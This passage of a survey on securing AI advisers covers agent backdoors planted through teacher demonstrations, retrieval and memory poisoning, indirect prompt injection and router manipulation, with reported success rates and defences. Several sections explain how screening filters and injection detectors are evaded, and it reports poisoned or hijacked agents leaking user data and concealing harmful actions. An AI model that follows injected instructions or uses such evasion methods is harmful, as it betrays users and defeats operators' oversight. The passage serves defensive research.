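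In the third route, the attacker reaches the training data indirectly, by hiding instructions in a website or tool that a strong "teacher" model uses while collecting demonstrations. If the teacher follows the instructions, the record of its harmful action may end up in the data used to train a cheaper "student" model. The hidden text manipulates the teacher while it is running, and training then stores the effect in the student's weights. Before this training, the same text succeeded 17% of the time against the tool-using student and 41% against the web student.

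Measuring task success didn't expose the attack, because an agent can leak a user's address and still complete the order. Further training that rewarded a poisoned agent for completing tasks raised its success on clean tasks from 35% to about 45%, but the agent still leaked information in more than 99% of triggered cases. A different backdoor, which sent the web agent to the attacker's site, was easier to notice because task success fell to 5%.

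The safeguards performed poorly. Boisvert and colleagues used four screening models to look for poisoned demonstrations. The best result was on web data from the third route, where one model caught 69.3% of the poisoned samples without flagging any clean ones. That would still have left more than 370 poisoned samples, and the web attack had begun to work at 225. A tool that monitored the model's internal activity caught every triggered case but also flagged at least 97% of harmless ones, partly because the data used to calibrate it differed from the real tasks.

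Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent is about to do. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue a command, which a sandbox or a list of permitted commands can block. This limits the harm but leaves the backdoor in the weights.

### Certificates that limit an attacker's influence

Another approach is to prove that a small amount of poison could not have changed an answer. One way is to split the training data into 50 separate parts, called shards, train one model on each, and let the models vote. A planted document then affects only the model trained on its shard. Each document's shard should depend only on that document's content. If documents were assigned in order, inserting one would move every later document to a different shard.

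Suppose 31 models recommend package A and 19 recommend package B. Each corrupted shard can move at most one vote from A to B. With five corrupted shards, A would still win by at least 26 to 24. Six could produce a 25–25 tie, which A wins only if the tie rule favours it. With seven, B could win 26 to 24. The certificate therefore covers five corrupted shards, or six if ties go to A, regardless of how many poisoned documents each contains.

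Protecting against 250 documents would require many more models. In the worst case, each document falls in a different shard, so A would need a lead of more than 500 votes. That takes at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the data, even if they all vote for A. Real attacks may be weaker. If 250 documents were spread evenly over 50 shards, each model would train on only five of them, and in the 2025 experiment even 100 failed to create a backdoor. The certificate can't account for this because it is based on the assumption that a single document can corrupt a model completely.

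The developer also has to train and run all 50 models, and each is likely to be less accurate because it is trained on only a fiftieth of the data. The guarantee fails if all the models start from the same poisoned base model. It applies to one question at a time and works best when the answer comes from a fixed list, since free-text answers are hard to count as votes. The guarantee doesn't show that the answer is right, because all the shards may contain the same accidental error.

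Sosnin and colleagues developed certificates that need only one model. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, each based on a gradient that gives the direction and size of the adjustment. Their method calculates how far the permitted poison could change each step. Suppose a model has one parameter, each step multiplies the average gradient of ten examples by 0.1, and each example's gradient is kept between −1 and 1. Replacing one example can then change the average by at most 0.2 and the parameter by at most 0.02 in the first step.

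By the second step, the parameter could lie anywhere in a small range, so the gradients of the clean examples are uncertain too. The method updates this range at every training step. If every parameter value in the final range gives the same answer, no permitted poison could have changed that answer. The result is inconclusive if the answers differ, because the calculated range may include values that no real attack could produce. The range is harder to keep narrow over long training, which is a serious obstacle for large language models.

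## How is the material an adviser retrieves poisoned?

An attacker who cannot reach an adviser's training data may still be able to add a page to the store the adviser searches. This is often easier, because many stores take in public wikis, crawled web pages, support tickets and users' uploads. It also works faster, since a new page can affect answers as soon as the search system indexes it.

### From store to answer

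Suppose the coding agent asks its adviser again which package should resize uploaded photographs. The store holds documentation pages, which software has split into passages. A model called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, and an index arranges the embeddings so that the system can find those near a given point without checking them all. When the question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding as well. The system then scores nearby passages by their similarity to the question, often with the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings *u* and *v*:

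$$s(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The system ranks the passages by score and keeps the best *k*, typically between 5 and 15 in the studies below. It then adds these to the prompt, and the language model writes its answer.

None of these steps checks whether a passage is true. Suppose *k* is 3 and the best genuine passages score 0.71, 0.68 and 0.66. A planted passage that scores 0.75 ranks first and displaces the 0.66 passage from the prompt.

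### Two conditions for a planted passage

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The search must return it for the attacker's chosen question (the *retrieval condition*), and once in the prompt, it must lead the model to the attacker's answer (the *generation condition*). These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a persuasive false article may not resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one for each condition.

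In the paper's best-known result, an attacker planted five passages per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions. The attacker could neither read the store nor query the language model. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, so the 97% is mainly of historical interest, but the two conditions for a successful attack apply to any system that retrieves text. A later attack, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needed only one planted text per question.

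Zou and colleagues designed each passage to produce the false answer even if it is the only one in the prompt. An attacker doesn't need each passage to work alone. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) uses a planted passage that works only in combination with genuine evidence. For example, genuine pages might recommend package A, and a planted page might state only that A has a new name, and give the name of a malicious package. A filter that looks for passages recommending the malicious package would not flag the planted page.

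An attacker who only wants to spoil the answer can ignore the generation condition, because a planted page that resembles the question can displace genuine evidence whatever else it contains. In *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of useless passages on an old model, Llama-2-7B. It answered 23.6% of questions correctly without retrieval, 8.0% with only useless passages, and 43.2% with one useful passage. Adding nine useless passages to the useful one cut accuracy to between 22% and 27%, depending on the order of the passages.

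False material can meet both conditions without an attacker. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) cite Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, which suggested putting glue on pizza. They attribute the error to unreliable content on indexed pages. The case counts as retrieval poisoning here because the material was false from the start, but it isn't evidence that anyone planted a page to steer the assistant.

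### Share of the store and share of the prompt

The language model reads only the passages that the search returns, so five planted passages can matter even though they make up only about 0.0002% of a store of 2.7 million. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) ranked Zou and colleagues' planted passages against the best genuine ones and found that the planted passages took 4.79 of the first five places on average.

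The table compares this attack with three from 2026. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, planted ten passages per question in a store of 100,000 documents. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted three false memories per question in an agent's memory. Apurba and colleagues planted one or two mislabelled records in their intrusion detector's store of 2,000 records.

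| Study | Planted | Share of store | Share of retrieved passages | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 per question | 0.0002% | About 96% | Attacker's answer to 97% of questions |
| Pathak and Sharma | 10 per question | 0.01% | 100% | Planted claim in 88% of answers |
| Karunanidhi | 3 per question | 1.2% | 20% | Accuracy fell from 85% to 30% |
| Apurba and colleagues | 1 or 2 in total | 0.05–0.1% | Not reported | No change |

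The intrusion detector's results did not change, even though its store had a larger share of planted records than the store of either of the first two systems. Its planted records were not aimed at particular queries, so the search could return them for only a few of the 499 test queries. Even then, at least three of the five records retrieved were genuine. An operator therefore needs to know the share of planted passages among those retrieved for a given question, because knowing that 99.99% of the whole store is clean reveals little about any one answer.

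The 88% in Pathak and Sharma's test doesn't measure how often the model would accept a falsehood about something it already knew. Their planted claim was a meaningless code, which made it easy to count in the answers, but the model had no prior knowledge that could contradict it.

### False memories

An agent also retrieves material from its own memory, and a false statement stored there can affect every later session that retrieves it. Karunanidhi tested this on a memory system called Aegis, using 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. Each question had its own history of roughly 250 exchanges. The attack added three short exchanges that repeated the question's wording and asserted a wrong answer, for instance that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. A language model wrote these exchanges in one pass, without testing them against the system's search.

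A false memory ranked first for every question. The search returned 15 memories, of which three on average were false. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%, and only part of the loss came from answers that repeated the false statement. Counting only those answers, as most studies of such attacks do, would understate the damage.

Aegis screens each memory before storing it. In a separate test, its full screening process caught 83.2% of instructions hidden in text and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. (The abstract's figure of 1.5% is for a version that omits the final check by a language model and caught only 62% of the instructions.) But the screening refused none of the 360 false memories. "15 playlists" looks no more suspicious than "20 playlists", so the screen would need the correct number to reject the false one.

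### Ranking by provenance

Aegis also records the channel through which each memory arrived, and its ranking favours trusted channels. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

$$\text{score} = w_s \cdot \text{similarity} + w_t \cdot \text{trust}$$

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages. The false memories arrived through an untrusted channel, but because they echoed the question, their similarity was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence. The table works through an example with the original weights and with a stronger weight on trust.

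| Memory | Similarity | Original (*w*ₛ = 0.60, *w*ₜ = 0.15) | Stronger (*w*ₛ = 0.45, *w*ₜ = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, trusted channel | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| False, untrusted channel | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Genuine, untrusted channel | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.450 |

With the original weights, the false memory outranks the genuine one from a trusted channel. The stronger weight reverses that order, but it also puts a perfect match from an untrusted channel below a mediocre match from a trusted one.

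Karunanidhi's results followed this pattern. Under attack, accuracy was 31.7% with the original weights, which was statistically indistinguishable from having no defence, and 47.5% with the stronger weights. When there was no attack but the genuine evidence came through an untrusted channel, the stronger weights reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%, because the search no longer returned the evidence for any question. That test is an extreme case, and if a tenth of the evidence came through untrusted channels, the system would presumably lose about a tenth of the answerable questions.

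Karunanidhi argues that no weight in between would work either, but tested only these two settings, on one memory system that is Karunanidhi's own product. The proposed alternative is to cap the share of retrieved memories that may come from untrusted channels. Nobody has tested this cap on Aegis, and it would have to be low, since three false memories in 15 were enough to cut accuracy to 30%. The cap would also depend on correct labels. If an agent summarises an untrusted page and the system labels the summary as trusted, the cap would not apply to any false claim the summary repeats.

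### Screening pages before they enter the store

A filter that checks documents before they enter a store could keep out planted pages. One such filter looks for hubs, which are documents that a search would return for many unrelated questions. It tests each new document against a set of sample questions and rejects the document if a search would return it for too many of them. Pathak and Sharma, who had proposed this filter, later showed how to get around it. They used ten passages that were all relevant to the same question and to no other. The filter admitted all ten, and they filled every place in the results for that question.

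Pathak and Sharma also tested a filter that detects when ten similar documents arrive together. It caught tight clusters, but when the researchers made the passages less alike, a combination of filters still let through enough to take 4.5 of the ten places on average. Checking for unnatural language did not help because the passages were ordinary prose.

Pathak and Sharma then proved a general limit. Let *A* be the distribution of attack uploads and *B* that of legitimate uploads, as the filter sees them. For any filter of this kind,

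$$\text{share of attacks caught} - \text{share of legitimate uploads rejected} \le \mathrm{TV}(A, B)$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.05, a filter that rejects 1% of legitimate uploads can catch at most 6% of attacks. The inequality holds for any two distributions, so it matters only if TV is small, which has to be measured.

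To measure this limit, the researchers trained a classifier on every signal they expected such a filter to have. It separated attacks perfectly from batches of real documents, including batches on niche topics. It failed only when they moved the embeddings of real batches to the thinly covered regions where the attack operates. It then did no better than chance, and caught 4.2% of attacks when set to reject 1% of legitimate uploads. How much the limit matters in practice therefore depends on how often real uploads land in those regions.

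The abstract claims that the attack defeats "every ingestion-time filter", but the proof covers only filters that base their decisions on the embeddings of new documents and a set of sample questions. It does not cover a filter that checks who submitted a document or compares the document's claims with a trusted source.

A detector can learn more by waiting until people use the store. Legitimate documents on a new topic should turn up for many different questions, while a planted cluster may turn up only for the question it targets. A detector that combined this variety of questions with the age of the documents caught all 300 attacks in Pathak and Sharma's test, at the same 1% rate of false alarms. They did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. Such an attacker could target a popular question, wait until the documents were no longer new, or send fake questions to simulate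 demand.

### Good rankings, bad decisions

Other filters examine passages after the search returns them and before they reach the prompt. Researchers often report how well such a filter ranks passages by suspicion, usually using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. However, a deployed filter needs a threshold to accept or reject each passage.

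Suppose a filter gives clean passages suspicion scores between 0.01 and 0.05 and poisoned ones scores between 0.10 and 0.30. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but if it rejects only passages that score above 0.5, it admits every poisoned passage.

Kumar and Sahaym found nearly the same result with their own filter. It caught every poisoned medical passage built from a published template. These passages were much shorter than the genuine ones, so the researchers padded them to normal length with shuffled words. The filter's AUROC was still 0.953, but at its chosen threshold it now missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages. A lower threshold that rejected 5% of clean passages would have missed only 32.1%. An operator could therefore recover much of the loss, but would first have to notice that the old threshold had stopped working.

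In another test, the filter's ranking itself got worse. The software that Zou and colleagues released puts the target question at the start of each planted passage, which helps the search find the passage but also makes it easier for filters to detect. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt a published filter called RAGuard and tested it on the original passages with and without that opening question. Removing the question lowered the filter's AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758 and raised the share of poisoned passages it missed from 19.1% to 76.3%. The search still returned 93% of the altered passages, but it covered only about 24,000 documents and would probably return fewer of them from a larger collection.

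The clue matters because many researchers have tested defences on passages that contain it. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations. At least eight used passages with the question inside, and 12 did not report how many clean passages the filter rejected at its working threshold. Without that rate, a reader cannot tell a good filter from one that rejects nearly everything. The share of a filter's alarms that are false also depends on how rare poisoned passages are. Kumar and Sahaym's tests were fairly small, with 40 questions for each set of documents, and they rebuilt most of the filters themselves.

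### A defence that looked better than it was

Apurba and colleagues' intrusion detector shows how the choice of comparison can make a defence look more effective than it is. Their check for mislabelled records ranks suspicious records lower instead of deleting them. They scored the detector with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each type of traffic equally.

| Poisoned records | Without defence | With defence | Reported "recovery" |
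|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 | 0.57 |

"Recovery" is the defended score divided by 0.270, the score with no poison and no defence, so it doesn't measure how much of the loss the defence restored. At 30% poisoning, recovery was 0.57, but the detector kept 0.167/0.270, or 62%, of its original score without the defence, so the defence made it slightly worse. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that lowering the rank of suspicious records also displaced useful ones.

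The detector was weak even without an attack. On the same queries, a conventional classifier without retrieval scored 0.678, so this fallback would have been the better choice for the task.

### Answering separately and voting

A system can also limit the influence of each retrieved passage instead of trying to identify the bad ones. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, asks the language model to answer from each one separately, and takes a vote. If package A gets seven votes and package B gets three, an attacker who replaces one of the passages supporting A can change the vote to 6–4, and A still wins. Replacing two can produce a 5–5 tie. Each replaced passage changes at most one vote, whatever the attacker writes, as in the vote among models trained on separate shards.

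Xiang and colleagues built a defence of this kind, called RobustRAG. One version counts votes among free-text answers by extracting keywords from each separate answer and counting each keyword at most once per answer. It then gives only the frequent keywords to the model for a final reply. The researchers mostly allowed one malicious passage in ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

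Separate answers work poorly when the evidence is spread over several passages. Suppose one page gives the version of the programming language that the website uses, and another lists the packages that work with that version. Neither page alone shows which package to install, so the ten separate answers may all be guesses or refusals. Separation blocks the planted claim that package A has a new name because no single prompt contains both that claim and the genuine recommendation, but it also blocks legitimate combinations of passages for the same reason.

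RobustRAG can put several passages in each group, but larger groups give weaker protection. If the system divides ten passages into five random pairs, the two passages needed for an answer share a group with probability 1/9. With two groups of five, the probability rises to 4/9, but one malicious passage can then control one of the two votes, which is enough for a tie. RobustRAG groups passages that are next to each other in the ranking, so the real chance depends on where the two needed passages rank.

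Voting also needs enough genuine passages that contain the answer, as Xiang and colleagues point out. The number of a user's playlists, for example, may appear in a single genuine memory. If 15 memories are retrieved and three are false, the false ones would then win by three votes to one, even though they make up only 20% of the total, because the other 11 are genuine but don't contain the answer. Pathak and Sharma found that planting documents was also easier for niche questions, which have few good sources. Their hub filter let through a document aimed directly at the question for 60.9% of the questions furthest from the usual topics, compared with 38.4% of those closest to them.

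When the attacker supplies most of the retrieved passages, voting favours the attacker. In Pathak and Sharma's attack, all ten passages made the same false claim, so ten separate answers could all agree. Allowing only one passage per source would help if the sources were independent, but an attacker can submit ten pages from ten accounts.

Removing the poison at that stage doesn't bring back the evidence it displaced. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of TrustRAG, a filter that removes groups of very similar passages, on the first five results for 100 questions. It removed 99% of the planted passages, but left no passages at all for 84 questions, so the model would have had to answer those from its training. When the filter received the five best genuine passages and the five planted ones, it removed nearly all the poison and kept about 88% of the genuine passages. A system could therefore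 retrieve more candidates than it needs, filter them, and then choose which to put in the prompt. The attacker can respond by planting more pages, though a larger group of similar passages may be easier to detect.

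## How is advice manipulated at the moment of use?

Advice is inference-manipulated when an attacker crafts the adviser's input or alters its reply before the consumer reads it. Cleaning the training data and the document store doesn't prevent this. The weights and stores are sound, so inspecting them afterwards will find nothing wrong.

### The query, the text and the message in transit

In the package example, an attacker could craft the agent's question, which corresponds to a sensor reading in a physical system. The attacker could also craft text the adviser must read to do its job, such as the issue ticket. Even if the adviser correctly names package A, someone with access to the connection could change the name to B before the agent reads it.

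Tampering in transit is the easiest of these to detect. The adviser can attach a digital signature, a code computed from the message with a secret key, and the agent can reject any reply that doesn't match its signature. However, a valid signature shows only that the message hasn't changed since the adviser sent it. *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, raises this limit with the question "How do you sign semantics?" If a crafted ticket has already led the adviser to name package B, the reply will still have a valid signature.

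Signatures also don't help when an agent reads messages from senders it has no reason to obey. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, describes a test that gave an agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board. The posts contained instructions to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so the rates don't predict how often it happens in ordinary use.

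### Small changes that add up

Suppose an adviser monitors a machine through 100 sensor readings. It multiplies each reading by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and recommends stopping the machine if the total is above zero. The current score is 0.4. An attacker who can alter each reading by at most 0.05 lowers those with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Every change then pushes the score down, by a total of

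$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{100} |w_i| = 0.05 \times 100 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

The score falls to −0.1, and the adviser recommends leaving the machine running.

Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out. If each reading were off by 0.05 in a random direction, the score would typically move by 0.05, a tenth as far as under the attack, and would almost never move by 0.4. An engineer who tests the adviser with random noise could therefore conclude that it is stable and miss the attack.

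The attack gets easier as the number of inputs grows. With 10,000 readings and weights of the same size, changing each one by 0.0005 would be enough. The attack gets harder if the attacker controls only some of the inputs, since altering 80 of the 100 readings by 0.05 would only bring the score to zero. Neural networks behave roughly linearly over small enough changes, so small alterations to the many pixels of an image can add up in the same way.

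### A certificate for small changes

*Randomised smoothing* replaces the adviser's single answer with a vote. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading in each copy, and takes the most common recommendation. If the winning recommendation has probability *p*, which must be more than one half, no change to the input shorter than

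$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share *p* of the probability below it, which is about 1.28 for *p* = 0.9. With σ = 0.5, *R* is therefore about 0.64. The guarantee works because changing the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a short shift leaves the new cloud overlapping heavily with the old one. It therefore can't turn a 90% majority into a minority, whatever the adviser does with each copy.

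The attack on the machine changes 100 readings by 0.05 each, which gives a length of 0.5, so a radius of 0.64 would rule it out. But the adviser in that example has a radius of only 0.4, because with σ = 0.5, its score of 0.4 stays positive in about 79% of noisy copies. Adding more noise wouldn't help, because for a linear adviser *p* falls just enough to keep the radius at 0.4.

The system also has to estimate *p* from a limited number of votes. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the 95% lower confidence bound on *p* is about 0.84, and the radius shrinks to roughly 0.5. If 900 of 1,000 agree, the radius is about 0.6. Each certified answer can therefore require hundreds or thousands of runs. The noise may also hide details that the adviser needs.

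The certificate doesn't cover a large change to a single reading, and it covers only tiny changes when there are many inputs. For 10,000 readings, a radius of 0.64 allows an average change of at most 0.0064 per reading. The certified recommendation may also have been wrong before anyone changed the input. The method suits text poorly because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and there is no obvious way to add Gaussian noise to a word.

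### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one sequence of tokens. In *indirect prompt injection*, somebody hides an instruction in text that the model processes for someone else, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* credits Simon Willison with identifying prompt injection in 2022 and with recognising that the problem is architectural, because nothing in the model separates data from commands. An injected instruction can replace the question the adviser was asked, whereas the attack on the machine distorted the adviser's judgement of that question.

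A planted falsehood would mislead even a reader who treats the document purely as evidence and obeys nothing in it, but an injected instruction would have no effect on that reader. An engineer can roughly tell which one caused a bad recommendation by running the adviser on two edited copies of the document, one without the instruction and one with the false claims corrected, and checking which edit restores the sound recommendation.

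Some documents contain both a false claim and an instruction. Suppose a ticket includes a false claim that the maintainers have withdrawn package A and an instruction to recommend package B. Either one alone may lead the adviser to recommend B. If the bad recommendation persists both when the engineer removes only the instruction and when they correct only the claim, they need to make both edits at once. Many injections also include a false claim that they come from the operator. That claim only lends authority to the instruction, so the engineer should remove the two together.

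An injection can also make the model produce false information. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents for six industrial tasks, such as procurement and customs classification. Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Injections classed as falsification succeeded most often in every task, at rates from 74% to 97%. A false entry in a form can be harder to notice than an unauthorised payment, because the user asked the model to fill in the form.

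Benchmarks of indirect prompt injection usually don't separate instructions that arrive with the task from instructions on pages in a store the system searches, so their success rates may include retrieval poisoning.

### One attempt or a hundred

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent take a harmful action and conceal it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least robust. The participants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't.

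An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can become likely to succeed when the attacker keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The table compares these figures with later ones, including results that the developer, Anthropic, reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5. It also includes figures for two models from an independent comparison by the security company Gray Swan, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

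| Model | Reported by | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 3.1% | – | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | – | 27.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | – | 8.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | iAfrica | – | – | 2.3% | – |
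| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | iAfrica | – | – | 94.3% | – |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of attacks matters. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's collection, while OpenAI used 1,810 from a wider period. Sol's rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% in one test and 27.0% in the other, so Claude Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% aren't directly comparable. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards.

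If every attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual figure is 63%, so some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others. Claude Opus 5 is an extreme case when it operates a computer through the screen. About 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. In coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success in 200 attempts.

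Few real attackers get 200 attempts at the same target without anyone noticing. But, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can use a single public page to target any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each had a 0.2% chance of obeying its instructions, the attacker would hijack 20 on average.

The measured success rate of attacks also depends on the grader. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two automated graders judged the same 14,560 runs. They classed similar shares as complete successes (5.6% and 5.3%) but different shares as partial successes (2.0% and 7.3%). This difference matters for advice because a partly successful attack may still have changed the recommendation.

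More capable models aren't reliably safer. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. In the competition, too, a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. But some comparisons between families may be unfair. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had been trained against Claude models, so its results for other models should be interpreted with caution.

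### Queries that choose the route or the plan

Some advisers choose which component handles a task. A model router, for example, estimates how difficult each question is, then sends the difficult ones to an expensive language model and the rest to a cheap one. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) showed that a user can get an easy question sent to the expensive model by adding a crafted sequence of text to it. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes attacks that instead send questions to a weaker model, which lowers the quality of the answers, or to a model with weaker safeguards.

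Suppose a router handles 10,000 questions a day. It sends 2,000 to a model that costs 10 cents a question and 8,000 to one that costs 1 cent, for a total of $280. If an attacker redirects 1,000 easy questions to the expensive model, the bill rises to $370, even though every answer may be correct. The operator could raise the router's threshold until the expensive model again receives only 2,000 questions. But if the attacker's crafted questions still score highest, 1,000 difficult questions from other users now go to the cheap model and get worse answers.

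The crafted text in the routing study had unusually high perplexity, so a filter could detect it. The filter stopped working when the attacker also optimised the text for low perplexity. The study suggests flagging users whose questions go to the expensive model unusually often. This can catch a persistent attacker without detecting the crafted text itself, but it will also flag an honest specialist who regularly asks difficult questions.

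Learned database advisers can be manipulated in a similar way. Suppose a planner can look up matching records one by one, at a millisecond each, or scan a whole table in 20 seconds. An attacker finds a combination of conditions for which the learned estimator predicts 100 matches when there are a million. The planner estimates that the lookups will take a tenth of a second and chooses them, but they take nearly 17 minutes. The attacker needs only permission to run queries and doesn't have to change the estimator or the data.

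A database can limit this damage by counting records as it finds them. If it abandons the plan after finding ten times the predicted number of records, it loses one second on 1,000 lookups and then scans the table, for a total of 21 seconds. The rule will also interrupt some queries that no one has manipulated just before they would have finished.

An index advisor, which recommends indexes based on recent queries, doesn't get such quick feedback. A burst of crafted queries just before it runs could make a useless index look valuable, and the database would then have to store and update that index. Limiting how much one account's queries count would help, but it would also underweight a legitimate reporting job that produces much of the load. If engineers later train the advisor on the same queries, this also becomes a case of training poisoning.

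### Separating data from instructions

If a model could reliably tell data from instructions, an injected instruction would have no effect. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, or train the model to rank the operator's instructions above those in documents. *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* argues that attackers can still imitate the markers or claim a higher rank, so prompt injection might be unsolvable in today's language models.

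Recent results suggest that training can still make the attack succeed much less often. After OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker, the model's failure rate against indirect injection in internal tests fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, although other changes to the model may have contributed. However, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over.

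Complete separation would also prevent useful work. A coding agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a ticket, so it couldn't do its job if it ignored all of them. The agent has to judge which instructions its user would endorse, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

### Typed outputs and narrow permissions

A more reliable separation gives the ticket to a language model without tools, which may return only a value of a fixed type, such as one name from a list of 40 approved packages. Ordinary software rejects any other output, and the agent that can install packages never receives the ticket. A crafted ticket can still make the model choose the wrong package, but it can't pass the agent a new instruction or the name of a package outside the list.

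The drawback is that the adviser can't recommend a better package that isn't on the list, or explain that none of the 40 is suitable. Adding a free-text field for comments would allow both, but it would also let instructions through again. A fixed type also doesn't make the choice reliable. Zhao and colleagues note that a typed value from a language model isn't guaranteed to be consistent or robust without a new model of the problem and a proof.

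Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do. Anthropic singles out agents that can both access private data and take actions, because an attacker could use them to steal the data or trigger unauthorised actions. An agent that reads tickets from strangers could therefore work without access to passwords and install packages only from a store that the company controls. These limits add work whenever a legitimate task needs something outside them.

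Having the model ask the user before consequential actions is less restrictive. OpenAI measured the effect of such a policy in workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. The tests didn't include injections, so they show only how well a model follows the policy when nothing is trying to override it. With the policy in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate of harmful outcomes was already low without the policy and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Each confirmation interrupts the user, who may start approving requests without reading them. Unlike a limit enforced by separate software, a policy in the prompt is also an instruction that an injection could try to override.

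### Checking the action

Anthropic's safeguards include probes that inspect incoming text for injected instructions. Its *auto mode* combines these probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded against models with extended thinking enabled. The number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

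| Test and safeguard | Model | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probes | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Coding, probes | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) |
| Computer use, probes | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Browser, auto mode | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Browser, auto mode | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

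Probes alone cut Claude Opus 5's hijack rate in coding by about two-thirds but made almost no difference for Mythos 5. Adding the check on actions coincided with a much larger reduction, even for Opus 4.8, which was easy to hijack without safeguards. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the action check, because auto mode also includes the probes, and the browser test used different attacks and allowed only ten attempts per scenario. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, and an attacker who studies the safeguards may succeed more often.

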